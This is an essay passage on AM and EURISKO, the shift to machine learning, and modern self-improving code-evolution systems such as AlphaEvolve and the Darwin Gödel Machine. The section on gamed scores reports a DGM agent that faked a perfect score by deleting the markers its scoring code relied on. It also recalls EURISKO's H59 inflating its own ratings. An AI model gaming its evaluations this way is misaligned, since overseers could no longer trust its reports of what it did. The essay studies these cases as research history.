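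The SAIL archive contains AM's main files, but they may not all come from the same version of the program. According to white-flame, in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, Lenat split one of the files named in the thesis into two. Another file, CON6, is much newer than the rest, so someone restoring AM may need one of the archive's older versions of it to match the program Lenat described.

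Lenat's draft appendix, *Traces of AM in Action* (1976), could help check whether the recovered files are the right ones. The published summary of a good run comes from a trace he labeled "nice", but the appendix also includes one labeled "unadulterated". If a restored AM produced a sequence of tasks similar to the unadulterated trace, the files would probably be the right ones, though the two sequences would not agree exactly because AM chose many of its examples at random.

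EURISKO was easier to revive. In 2024 a programmer called seveno4 ran it in Medley, a modern version of Interlisp, and White_Flame relays the report that this took "almost no changes". Anyone can now compile and start Lenat's program with a few commands and choose how much of its reasoning it prints. This confirms that EURISKO existed as a working program, which was the most basic point in doubt. Running it does not by itself reproduce the 11 heuristics from the mathematics run, the chip designs or the winning fleets. The archive also contains files on the Traveller war game, scattered among Lenat's other work. The people restoring EURISKO said in 2024 that they planned to release those files later.

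### A raw log from 1981

The archive also holds run records that Lenat did not prepare for publication. He saved one on 24 March 1981, about three months before the first tournament (Lenat, 1981). It makes EURISKO look much less impressive than the published examples do.

EURISKO began with familiar mathematical concepts and found 200 perfect squares and 78 primes. At task 16 it applied H1, a rule for specializing anything that is only occasionally useful, to H1 itself, as Lenat had once done, because more than four-fifths of H1's results were "trash". EURISKO created six new versions of H1, and later eleven of another rule, H5, by changing the contents of randomly chosen slots.

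Only two of these seventeen changes affected the conditions under which a rule would run. One made H1 count only a concept's direct applications when calculating how often the concept succeeded. The other replaced "at least" with "exactly" in a numerical test in H5. Most of the rest had little effect on what the rules did. EURISKO deleted words from a rule's English description, lowered the rule's worth, changed a printing setting or replaced the rule's name with the name of one of its variants. It made the same change to the printing setting twice. Later in the log, twelve of the seventeen new rules are listed as having no known applications.

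EURISKO also made the same conjecture about H5 six times in a row, under six different names, and the resulting task had sixteen reasons in its favor and the maximum priority of 1000. AM ignored a reason that repeated an earlier one word for word, but EURISKO apparently counted the differently named copies as separate evidence when it rated the task.

At task 186 EURISKO began looking for examples of Anything, its most general concept, and collected 951. Lenat interrupted the program two tasks later and found that some examples were lists nested inside one another. One had 98 elements, its first element had 97, the first element of that had 96, and so on. Each list appears to have contained the previous one twice, so its written length at least doubled each time. Doubling 98 times multiplies the length by about 3 × 10^29. Such a list can use little memory if its parts are shared, but no computer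 could print it in full. When Lenat tried to look at the concept, the machine ran out of memory.

This single log comes from a program still under development, so it cannot show how well EURISKO usually worked. The version may also have been small, since it reported 57 kinds of slot at the start, while Lenat wrote that EURISKO had almost a thousand by 1981. The log is still valuable because nobody selected it to impress readers. It supports Lenat's published statement that a rule applied to itself mostly produces useless variants. It also shows that this happens because many of the small slots that make up a heuristic have little to do with what the rule achieves, although dividing the heuristic this way makes a change less likely to break the code.

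EURISKO wrote rules to avoid repeating its mistakes, such as rules against changing AND to OR. The March log also shows that it started with a class called HindSightRule and three heuristics called HAvoid, HAvoid2 and HAvoid3, whose names suggest templates for such rules. If they were templates, EURISKO learned to avoid a mistake by filling in blanks in a rule Lenat had already written, which is useful but much less than inventing the rule.

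Anyone can now answer that question by reading the code. They can also answer several of Ritchie and Hanna's questions about AM, such as what counts as "structurally similar" and how much mathematics the hacks contained, and check whether Canonize was as narrow as Haase believed. These answers will apply to the surviving versions, which may differ from those that produced the published results.

The code is much less helpful for judging how far the results depended on Lenat, because unless he saved a record, it doesn't show which heuristics he deleted or rewarded during the fleet work. If the Traveller files turn out to be complete, however, researchers can run EURISKO from the original starting fleet without his help and compare its results with those of a simpler search.

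## Why hand-written heuristics gave way to machine learning

Lenat left EURISKO in 1984 to start the Cyc project, and few other researchers continued with programs of the same kind. No experiment had shown that the approach could not work. Researchers wrote down some reasons for the change at the time, but other explanations became possible only after learning programs had succeeded.

### The cost of writing rules

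Lenat had wanted programs to find their own heuristics because interviewing experts was slow. Hand-written rules also had to be maintained after an expert system went into use. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used an expert system called XCON to check customers' orders and work out how the parts fitted together. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that the system was becoming harder to change. The company kept using it, so hand-written rules could be worth maintaining in a narrow field. A program meant to work in many fields would have needed far more of them.

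EURISKO, which generated its own heuristics, found only 11 valuable ones in 500 hours of mathematics. Programs that learned from labeled examples did better. In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. A plant pathologist supplied one set, and a program derived the other from 290 descriptions of diseased plants. On 340 further cases, the learned rules ranked the correct disease first 97.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the expert's rules.

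This evidence is unusually direct because both sets of rules were tested on the same cases, and neither the expert nor the program had seen the answers. But it comes from one study in a field with plenty of labeled cases, and people had chosen the features that described each plant. The learned rules were also ordinary if-then rules, so at this stage machine learning had changed how researchers obtained rules but not their form.

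### When more rules made a program slower

EURISKO's design was based on the assumption that a program with more good heuristics would perform better. Steven Minton tested a similar assumption at Carnegie Mellon University with PRODIGY, a planning program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. At each step, PRODIGY had to choose which goal to pursue, which action to try and which objects to use. Control rules made it select, prefer or reject particular options.

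PRODIGY learned these rules by explanation-based learning, which needs only one example but requires a complete and correct theory of the field. Suppose the planner has to stack block A on B and B on C. If it puts A on B first, it must take A off again before it can lift B. The program can prove from the definitions of the moves that this order wastes moves. It then keeps only the conditions the proof used, dropping details such as the blocks' names. The result is a rule about the order in which to build any such tower.

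A rule obtained in this way is correct, but it can still slow the program down. PRODIGY has to test the rule's conditions even in situations where the rule turns out not to apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, therefore required the total benefit of using a rule to exceed the total cost of testing it. Minton expressed this as a formula:

```
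utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average cost of testing
```

Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds whenever it applies, but applies only once in every 100 tests. It saves an average of half a millisecond per test. If each test takes one millisecond, the rule slows the program by half a millisecond per test on average, even though its advice is always right. A large collection of such rules can take more time than it saves, which researchers called the utility problem.

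*Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) describes how PRODIGY measured the usefulness of its own rules and dropped any that took more time to test than they were estimated to save. *Learning Search Control Knowledge* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), a review of Minton's book of the same name, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it ran two to three times as fast in tests on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Hand-written rules gave only slightly better results.

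Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from choices that had failed or from goals that interfered with each other. Similarly, the surviving rules from EURISKO's H12 only excluded bad changes. PRODIGY also had a mild form of EURISKO's problem with assigning credit. A useless rule could get some of the credit for time a good rule had saved, so the program might misjudge both.

Zito-Wolf points out that the speedup was smaller than the theory of search suggests. If rules cut the choices at each step from ten to five, a search six steps deep becomes 64 times smaller, and a deeper search shrinks even more. Minton's results did not clearly show this growing advantage. PRODIGY also could learn only what its theory already implied, so it could get faster at planning but not discover new facts about the world.

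Other planners had similar trouble. *COMPOSER*, a paper on a later learning system, cites four studies in which learning made planning worse. Oren Etzioni argued in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) that the method depends on finding nonrecursive explanations. A recursive explanation repeats the same step, for example once for each block in a tower, so the rule derived from it may fit only towers of one height. Etzioni's theory also predicted that a program called STATIC could sometimes match PRODIGY by analyzing the problem definition, without training examples.

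The utility problem is therefore well documented for planners, but its role in EURISKO's decline is less certain. The failed rule H12′ had used computing time without any benefit, but Lenat did not report whether EURISKO as a whole slowed down as it accumulated rules.

### Learning when an operation helps

Tom Mitchell, who had worked on Meta-DENDRAL, took a different approach to learning heuristics in LEX, a program he developed with Paul Utgoff and Ranan Banerji and described in a 1983 paper. LEX solved calculus integrals. People supplied the operations, and the program learned when to use each one.

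One of the operations was integration by parts, which replaces ∫u dv with uv − ∫v du. It helps only if the new integral is easier than the old one. For ∫3x cos x dx, choosing u = 3x leaves ∫3 sin x dx, which is easy, but choosing u = cos x leaves an integral containing x² sin x, which is harder than the original.

LEX learned by repeatedly making up a practice problem, solving it by search, labeling the steps it had taken, and revising its heuristics. It labeled a step on the most efficient solution as a positive example of when to use that step's operation, and a step leading away from that solution as a negative example.

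LEX kept track of every rule in its vocabulary that fitted all the examples so far, a set that Mitchell called a version space. To save memory, it stored only the most specific and most general members. After its success with 3x cos x, the most specific rule covered only that expression, and the most general covered any product of two functions. A success with 3x sin x then widened the specific rule to 3x times any trigonometric function. A failure with u = sin x narrowed the general rule, for instance by requiring u to be a polynomial. LEX could then make up a practice problem that some of the remaining rules covered and others did not.

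LEX eliminated candidate rules more systematically than EURISKO had after H12′ failed, but it depended on a clear standard of success, which was whether the program had solved the integral with little computation. AM had no such standard for judging a new concept.

LEX also depended on the vocabulary people gave it. Utgoff found that one method for integrating powers of cosine works only for odd powers, but LEX had no term for odd numbers, so it could not represent the correct rule. He wrote a program that derived the missing term from the structure of the problem. Learning from examples thus raised the question AM had been built to study, which is where useful new concepts come from.

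### Learning to judge a position

Game-playing programs had learned from experience long before Lenat wrote AM. In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that rated each position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. The program compared this rating with the one it reached by looking several moves ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the first rating closer to the second, since looking ahead usually gives a better estimate.

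Samuel wrote 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that contributed least. After eight to ten hours of play it was a better player than Samuel. However, it only chose among features he had supplied. He wanted it to invent its own, but had found no satisfactory way to do this.

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, went further in the early 1990s with TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. It rated positions with a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a large number of adjustable weights. The network estimated the value V of the current position, and after each move the program corrected its previous estimate. In simplified form:

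```
change in weights = α × (V after the move − V before the move) × gradient of V before the move
```

The gradient measures how much each weight affected the earlier estimate, and α is a small number that limits the size of each correction. If a position turns out better than the network estimated, the change raises its estimate for similar positions. At the end of a game, the actual result replaces the later estimate. TD-Gammon's weights could not alter that result, so they could not inflate their own score as H59 had.

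A version of TD-Gammon that received only the raw board position played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had used features designed by people and moves chosen by an expert. Adding the hand-designed features to TD-Gammon made it stronger. After 1.5 million practice games, a later version lost a 40-game series against Bill Robertie, one of the world's best players, by one point. Learning could therefore replace much of the human advice about backgammon, but in the 1990s the best results still came from combining learning with that advice.

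### Methods that researchers could score

A backgammon program has an obvious measure of success, and researchers soon had measures for many other learning programs. Pat Langley, who had built the law-finding program BACON, promoted this change as an editor of the journal *Machine Learning*. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) argued that most learning algorithms were too complex to analyze mathematically, so researchers would have to study them by experiment. He thought they could do this well because, like physicists and chemists, they could control many of the conditions.

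David Aha and other graduate students at the University of California, Irvine, began collecting datasets in a public archive in 1987. With a shared dataset, researchers could train different programs on the same examples, test them on the same unseen cases and compare their accuracy. Such comparisons became routine in the following years, and papers without them became hard to publish.

Standard tests suited programs that sorted cases into known categories, like the one for soybean diseases. AM and EURISKO could not be scored this way, because there was no standard test for a new concept or heuristic. Researchers could demonstrate progress more easily with programs that were easy to score, but this does not show that those programs were better in general. In *The Changing Science of Machine Learning* (2011), Langley himself regretted that the field had concentrated on simple tasks such as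 classification and neglected others, including problem solving and scientific discovery.

### Cheaper computing and more data

Pedro Domingos's *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (2012) argues that learning from examples is often affordable where programming by hand is not, and that more data makes harder problems practical. Michele Banko and Eric Brill had illustrated the value of more data in 2001, when they trained several programs on up to a billion words of text to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". All the programs were still improving at the largest size, and the extra text mattered more than the choice of program.

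The best-known demonstration came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition for recognizing objects in photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million labeled images using two graphics processors. The network's top five guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, which used hand-designed image features.

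AM could benefit less from faster machines, because a longer run might only have produced more useless concepts. A network learning from labeled photographs is corrected by every example and usually improves with more of them.

Much of the change happened before computing became cheap, so cheap computing cannot explain all of it. Shalizi (2023), in *The Formation of the Statistical Learning Paradigm*, dates the formation of the modern field to about 1985–2000, well before the ImageNet result. Shalizi adds that today's researchers would find many earlier attempts at learning machines unintelligible. The meaning of "learning" therefore changed along with the methods.

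### Lenat's case for more knowledge

Lenat saw the same difficulties but came to almost the opposite conclusion. In their 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum attributed the limits of AM and EURISKO to too little starting knowledge, and they saw the same problem in expert systems. An expert system without common sense could, for example, diagnose a rusty car with measles because of its reddish spots. They argued that people deal with unfamiliar situations by falling back on general knowledge or finding an analogy in a distant field, and that a program would need to know a great deal before it could do either.

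Their plan had three stages. People would first write a broad base of knowledge by hand. The program would then know enough to learn faster by reading, and once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would make discoveries of its own. They estimated that the first stage would require fewer than a million frames, about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. The figure of a million came from several rough calculations. One assumed that a person stores four new memories an hour, which gives about 800,000 over the 200,000 hours from birth to age 21.

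Lenat had already begun this work with Cyc. The team went through encyclopedia articles and wrote down what readers were expected to know to understand each sentence. Readers of a sentence about using coke to turn ore into metal, for example, are expected to know that metal is worth more than ore and coke, since otherwise no one would bother making it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum rejected other routes. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the false hopes of researchers who wanted an elegant solution. They also doubted that running many processors at once would help with most difficult tasks. A million people could not cure cancer in a fifth of a second, because each round of experiments depends on the results of the last. This is a good objection for cancer research, but it applies less to learning from existing text or photographs, which many processors can work through at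 the same time.

By 1995 the team had spent 100 person-years on Cyc. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written statements about them. Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc* puts the totals after forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, which is four times the estimated cost and ten times the estimated labor. By these figures, the team added about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 afterwards. The two counts may not measure exactly the same thing, but they show no sign of the rapid growth that was supposed to follow once Cyc knew enough to read.

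Cyc found paying customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a company called Lucid was using it with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a certain heart operation, and the system was meant to explain each match. This service is useful, but it applies the first stage of the plan, not the discovery program of the third. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc achieved general intelligence and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus had complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's abilities.

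Marcus, a cognitive scientist, viewed Cyc more favorably than most. He called it "neither a success nor a failure" and noted that its company had survived for decades while much richer AI companies had gone bankrupt. He also quoted Ken Forbus, a researcher at Northwestern University, who credited Cyc with first demonstrating that explicit, logical statements could capture a significant part of common sense. In a joint paper published shortly before Lenat's death in 2023, Lenat and Marcus argued that Cyc could show each step of its reasoning, which language models could not reliably do, and proposed combining the two.

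Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of a "pen" that holds a box in one sentence and ink in another, which a program can understand only if it knows the sizes of things. Language models now handle such sentences easily, using knowledge they learned from text without anyone entering it as rules. So Lenat was wrong that people would have to write this knowledge by hand before a machine could learn from reading, though he may still have been right that a program needs broad knowledge to perform well in unfamiliar situations.

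Nobody appears to have published a run of a program like AM or EURISKO that used Cyc's knowledge, so Cyc did not test Lenat's explanation of why those two programs had stopped.

### Go with and without human games

Go later allowed a comparison much closer to a controlled test. EURISKO had played it poorly, and programs with hand-written Go knowledge remained far below professional strength for decades. Go programs improved sharply from 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move partly by playing out many games from it and counting the wins.

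DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, combined this kind of search with neural networks in AlphaGo. The developers first trained a network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games on an internet server. The program then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started with random play and received only the rules and the results of its own games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. The two programs also differed in network design, so this result alone does not show what the human games contributed. DeepMind therefore trained a network of the new design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught one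 was beating it within a day of training.

Human examples were thus a helpful but unnecessary starting point, at least in a game with exact rules, fast simulation and a definite winner. People still designed AlphaGo Zero's search procedure and learning method. The program did not rewrite either, whereas EURISKO had tried to rewrite its own rules and code.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and its critics

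Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, argued in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that search and learning, two general methods that make use of growing computing power, have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a field. In his view, building in such knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress later slows, and a simpler method with more computation overtakes it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

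Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them using thousands of features that people had designed and largely tuned. It showed that massive search could beat programs that tried to imitate human thought, but it still relied on human knowledge.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the successful vision networks were also full of human design. For instance, people built the layers to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, rather than leaving the network to learn this. People also had to collect and label the images. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, argued that learning everything from examples works well when examples are plentiful, but that a built-in model of the problem is valuable when they are scarce. Domingos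 had likewise warned that successful applications require much "black art" that textbooks rarely explain.

These replies weaken the claim that human knowledge does not matter, but people do now put more of that knowledge into designing the learning method and choosing the data, and less into rules about particular situations. Sutton's advice to build in only the methods by which a program can find knowledge is close to what Lenat hoped to do in 1976. EURISKO was a search program designed to learn, but it lacked a reliable way to turn more computing time into better rules.

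Sutton's essay and the lessons people draw from AlphaGo Zero are explanations in hindsight, so they could not have influenced researchers in the 1980s. The complaints those researchers recorded were about the labor of writing rules, the resources needed to test them and the difficulty of comparing programs. Lenat and Feigenbaum considered larger neural networks and dismissed them. Given the computers and data then available, this was a reasonable judgment about the next few years, though not about the next few decades.

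### Hand-written heuristics that remain

The change was slow and is still incomplete. Samuel's program was learning to play checkers 17 years before the AM thesis. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluated positions with hand-written rules alone until 2020, when its developers added a neural network. They removed those rules in 2023 but kept many hand-written rules for deciding which moves to examine less deeply, and they test proposed changes over thousands of games.

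Planners also rely on heuristics that people devised. Fast-Forward, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel developed around 2000, estimates its distance from a goal by ignoring anything that actions undo. In this simplified problem, a robot that moves to another room also remains in the first. A plan is easy to find, and its length is a useful guide to the difficulty of the real problem. The heuristic needs no training examples and works in any field that someone can describe in the planner's language.

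SAT solvers, which engineers use to check chip designs, combine hand-written heuristics with a form of learning. A solver tries to make a large set of logical conditions true at once. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and records a new condition that rules out that combination. A common heuristic is to concentrate next on the variables involved in recent contradictions. Solvers regularly delete the learned conditions that seem least useful, because checking all of them would take too long. Minton measured the same trade-off in PRODIGY, between the time that learned rules save and the time it takes to check them.

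## Modern experiments in which language models propose the changes

Hand-written heuristics became rarer, but researchers still use AM and EURISKO's loop of proposing, testing and keeping changes. Since 2023, several groups have used a language model to propose the changes. A language model has learned from a large amount of existing code which changes make sense, so it can edit programs much longer than AM's two-line definitions, and the edited programs often still run.

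### FunSearch

In December 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first well-known system of this kind, FunSearch, in *Nature*. Its best-known result was on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible, with no three on a line, from a grid in which each coordinate has one of three values. In eight dimensions, the largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

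FunSearch searched for a short function that gave every point a priority, rather than for the points themselves. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that broke the rule about lines. The function was a search heuristic, so FunSearch resembles EURISKO more than AM in what it produced. Unlike EURISKO, it could measure each new heuristic by the size of the resulting set.

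Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch needed millions of proposals from its language model to improve a single function of at most 10 to 20 lines, and that it gained nothing from larger models. Their own system, also called AlphaEvolve, needs only thousands of proposals and can work on hundreds of lines at once.

### How AlphaEvolve works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, with markers around the parts it may change, and a function that scores any version of the program. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

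1. Choose a parent program from a database of earlier versions, together with a few others as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for changing the parent. The user can add background such as equations or research papers.
3. Ask a language model for an edit, which consists of a piece of code to find and the code that should replace it.
4. Apply the edit and score the new program. Easy tests come first, and only promising programs go on to the expensive ones.
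5. Store the program and its scores. The database favors good programs but also preserves different kinds of program, so that one early success does not take over the search.

Novikov and colleagues used two of Google's models, a fast one for most of the proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones.

The edits can be far more ambitious than AM's. In one task, AlphaEvolve began with a standard numerical method for finding faster ways to multiply matrices. The method produced approximate numbers, but an exact algorithm needs exact ones. AlphaEvolve added, among other things, a penalty that pushed the numbers toward whole and half values, a setting for the penalty's strength, and code to change that strength during the run. Lenat and Harris had foreseen that changes that must match one another would be difficult to make, but a language model can often make them in a single edit.

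AlphaEvolve does not change the scoring function, so a candidate program cannot credit itself with other programs' successes, as the heuristic H59 did in EURISKO. A candidate can still exploit a mistake in the scoring.

### What AlphaEvolve found

The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48. Some other methods already used fewer than 49, but they do not work on matrices made of blocks and so cannot be extended to larger matrices in the same way. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known result for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

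Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one, one more than the previous record. But each gain was new to mathematicians, whereas nearly everything of value that AM found was already in textbooks.

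AlphaEvolve also wrote a heuristic for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. It developed the heuristic in a simulator, as EURISKO had done with its fleets. Google then tested the heuristic on recent data that the search had not used, and deployed it. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This result is better evidence than EURISKO's tournament wins that a heuristic found in a simulator can be useful outside it.

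Another of AlphaEvolve's heuristics made an important calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, and cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of the kind of model it depends on, but it did not change its own search procedure.

### Removing one part at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the system performs without it. Lenat ran a few ablations on AM. Novikov and colleagues ran them more systematically, and several of theirs correspond to questions about the older programs.

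| Part removed | What happened instead | Related question about AM and EURISKO |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The model received the same starting program every time | How much did they gain by building on earlier results? |
| Context | The prompt had no added background on the problem | Were they short of knowledge? |
| Evolving prompts | The model no longer helped to write its own instructions | Did they need better meta-heuristics? |
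| Editing the whole file | AlphaEvolve could change only one function | Is it better to edit small pieces? |
| Larger model | A single small model proposed every edit | How good were their variation operators? |

Every one of these changes made the results worse on matrix multiplication. The researchers also tried the first two on the problem of touching spheres, and both made the results worse there too. They averaged three runs for each setting.

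The evolution result supports Lenat's view of discovery as a cycle in which each round uses the products of the last. The context result fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that a discovery program needs broad knowledge. But it is a weak test, because even with a bare prompt the model has everything it learned in training.

AlphaEvolve's evolving prompts are the nearest equivalent to EURISKO's meta-heuristics. The language model suggests instructions for making better edits, and AlphaEvolve develops them in a separate database. Evolving the prompts helped, which is evidence that a program can improve its own advice about how to search, at least when an outside score shows whether the advice worked.

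AlphaEvolve did better when it could edit whole files and so change more of the program at once, which contrasts with Lenat's experience with small slots. Small slots may therefore have compensated for crude operators rather than being something every discovery program needs.

None of these ablations replaced the language model with hand-written operators while leaving everything else the same. That comparison would be the most informative about AM and EURISKO.

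### Comparisons with simpler searches

Lenat never tested EURISKO's fleet designs against a simpler search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made this kind of comparison for modern systems in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. For one baseline, they asked a language model for many separate programs and kept the best. For the other, they showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors and asked for more. Neither baseline gave high-scoring programs a better chance of being shown to the model.

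On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each, the method that generated separate programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the method that reused earlier programs did so on six. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a much smaller budget, but on the touching spheres problem it reached only 438 against AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change with more runs.

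These results make it doubtful that elaborate rules for choosing parent programs contribute much. The exact formula for ranking tasks in AM also mattered little. The results do not contradict AlphaEvolve's ablations, since the budgets and systems were different and the better baseline did reuse earlier programs.

How people set up the problem made a larger difference. In one of the nine problems, the goal was to find the smallest possible value of a certain quantity. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines matched it. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions more easily. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the earlier one. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best known arrangement in all three runs when the prompt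 included expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had raised the same objection to BACON. Gideoni and colleagues could measure the effect because they changed the setup but kept the search the same.

Researchers outside Google have built open versions of these systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for instance, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

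### What the changes consist of

A program's score can rise whether it has found a new idea or only better settings for an old one. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 complete 100-step runs of four systems on mathematical and programming problems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*

The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. Edits that changed an algorithm's structure, made it more efficient or added an outside software library were rarer but more likely to raise the score. The researchers also took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a standard optimizer adjust their numbers, using only 24 tests per program. This improved 22 of them. The researchers could compare 15 of the adjusted programs with the best program from the whole run, and 13 were at least as good. On these mathematical problems, much of the language model's later work was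 tuning that a method needing less computation could have done.

In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Not all of the repeats were wasted, since a program may need an old line in a new place. But the pattern resembles the repeated changes in EURISKO's log of March 1981 and could be a sign of saturation.

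When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the prompt that had led to a breakthrough, it almost never wrote the same program again. The new programs still reached a median of about 76% of the original score. Breakthroughs therefore seem to depend partly on the material the search has collected and partly on luck.

### A coding agent that edits itself

While AlphaEvolve improves programs that users give it, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improves a coding agent, which is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues named it after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change its own code only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real coding agent, so the DGM tests each change instead.

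The DGM keeps an archive of agents, which starts with just one. At each step it chooses an agent, usually one that scores well and has few descendants. The agent reviews records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive with its test score. Even a weak agent has some chance of being chosen later. The language model inside the agents stays the same.

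Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with reduced versions on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The table gives the share of tasks solved after 80 steps.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; each agent changes only the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
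| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The models in these tests are now old, so the differences between the scores matter more than the scores themselves. The third row separates ordinary improvement from self-improvement. When one fixed agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full gain. Letting improved agents make the later changes added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference there is probably real, although Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for the reduced versions.

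The archive mattered even more, because without it one bad change made every later change harder and the agent barely improved. EURISKO had a similar weakness when it edited the Lisp system it was running on. The DGM changes copies, so it can abandon a broken agent and return to an older one. About half of the agents it made on SWE-bench could still edit code. That is a far higher success rate than EURISKO had when it applied a rule to itself, but being able to edit code is a much lower standard.

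The successful changes were practical. They let agents view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a particular piece of text, and make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. These features also helped when the researchers switched the agent to a different model. With a newer model on SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. In two such tests on Polyglot, the gain was only about one percentage point.

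### Gamed scores and lucky ones

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to reduce one kind of hallucination, in which agents reported using tools they had not used. Some of the changes helped, but one agent earned a perfect score without solving the underlying problem, by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect false reports. H59 had similarly raised a score by interfering with a record that the evaluation relied on. The archive stores every change, so people could trace what the agent had done.

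Scores can also be misleading without any tampering. If a system tests many candidates on a few tasks, the highest score is probably partly luck. The best DGM agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but only 30.7% of the full set. The starting agent solved about 14% of both.

Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem in programs that decide how to question a language model and combine its answers. The evolved programs scored more than ten percentage points lower on new mathematics questions than on those used in the search. A simple majority vote over several answers dropped by only about five points and scored higher than the evolved programs on the new questions. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new questions were harder, but the evolved programs also scored lower in repeated tests on the old questions than the search had recorded.

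In programming contests with both public and hidden tests, Pelleriti and colleagues found that two of the four systems they studied overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, producing programs that did better on the public tests and worse on the hidden ones. An outside judge improves on EURISKO's worth ratings, but it needs tests that were not used in the search.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

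People wrote the DGM's procedure for deciding what an agent should change next, and the agents could not alter it. Later systems have modified other parts of the DGM's design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

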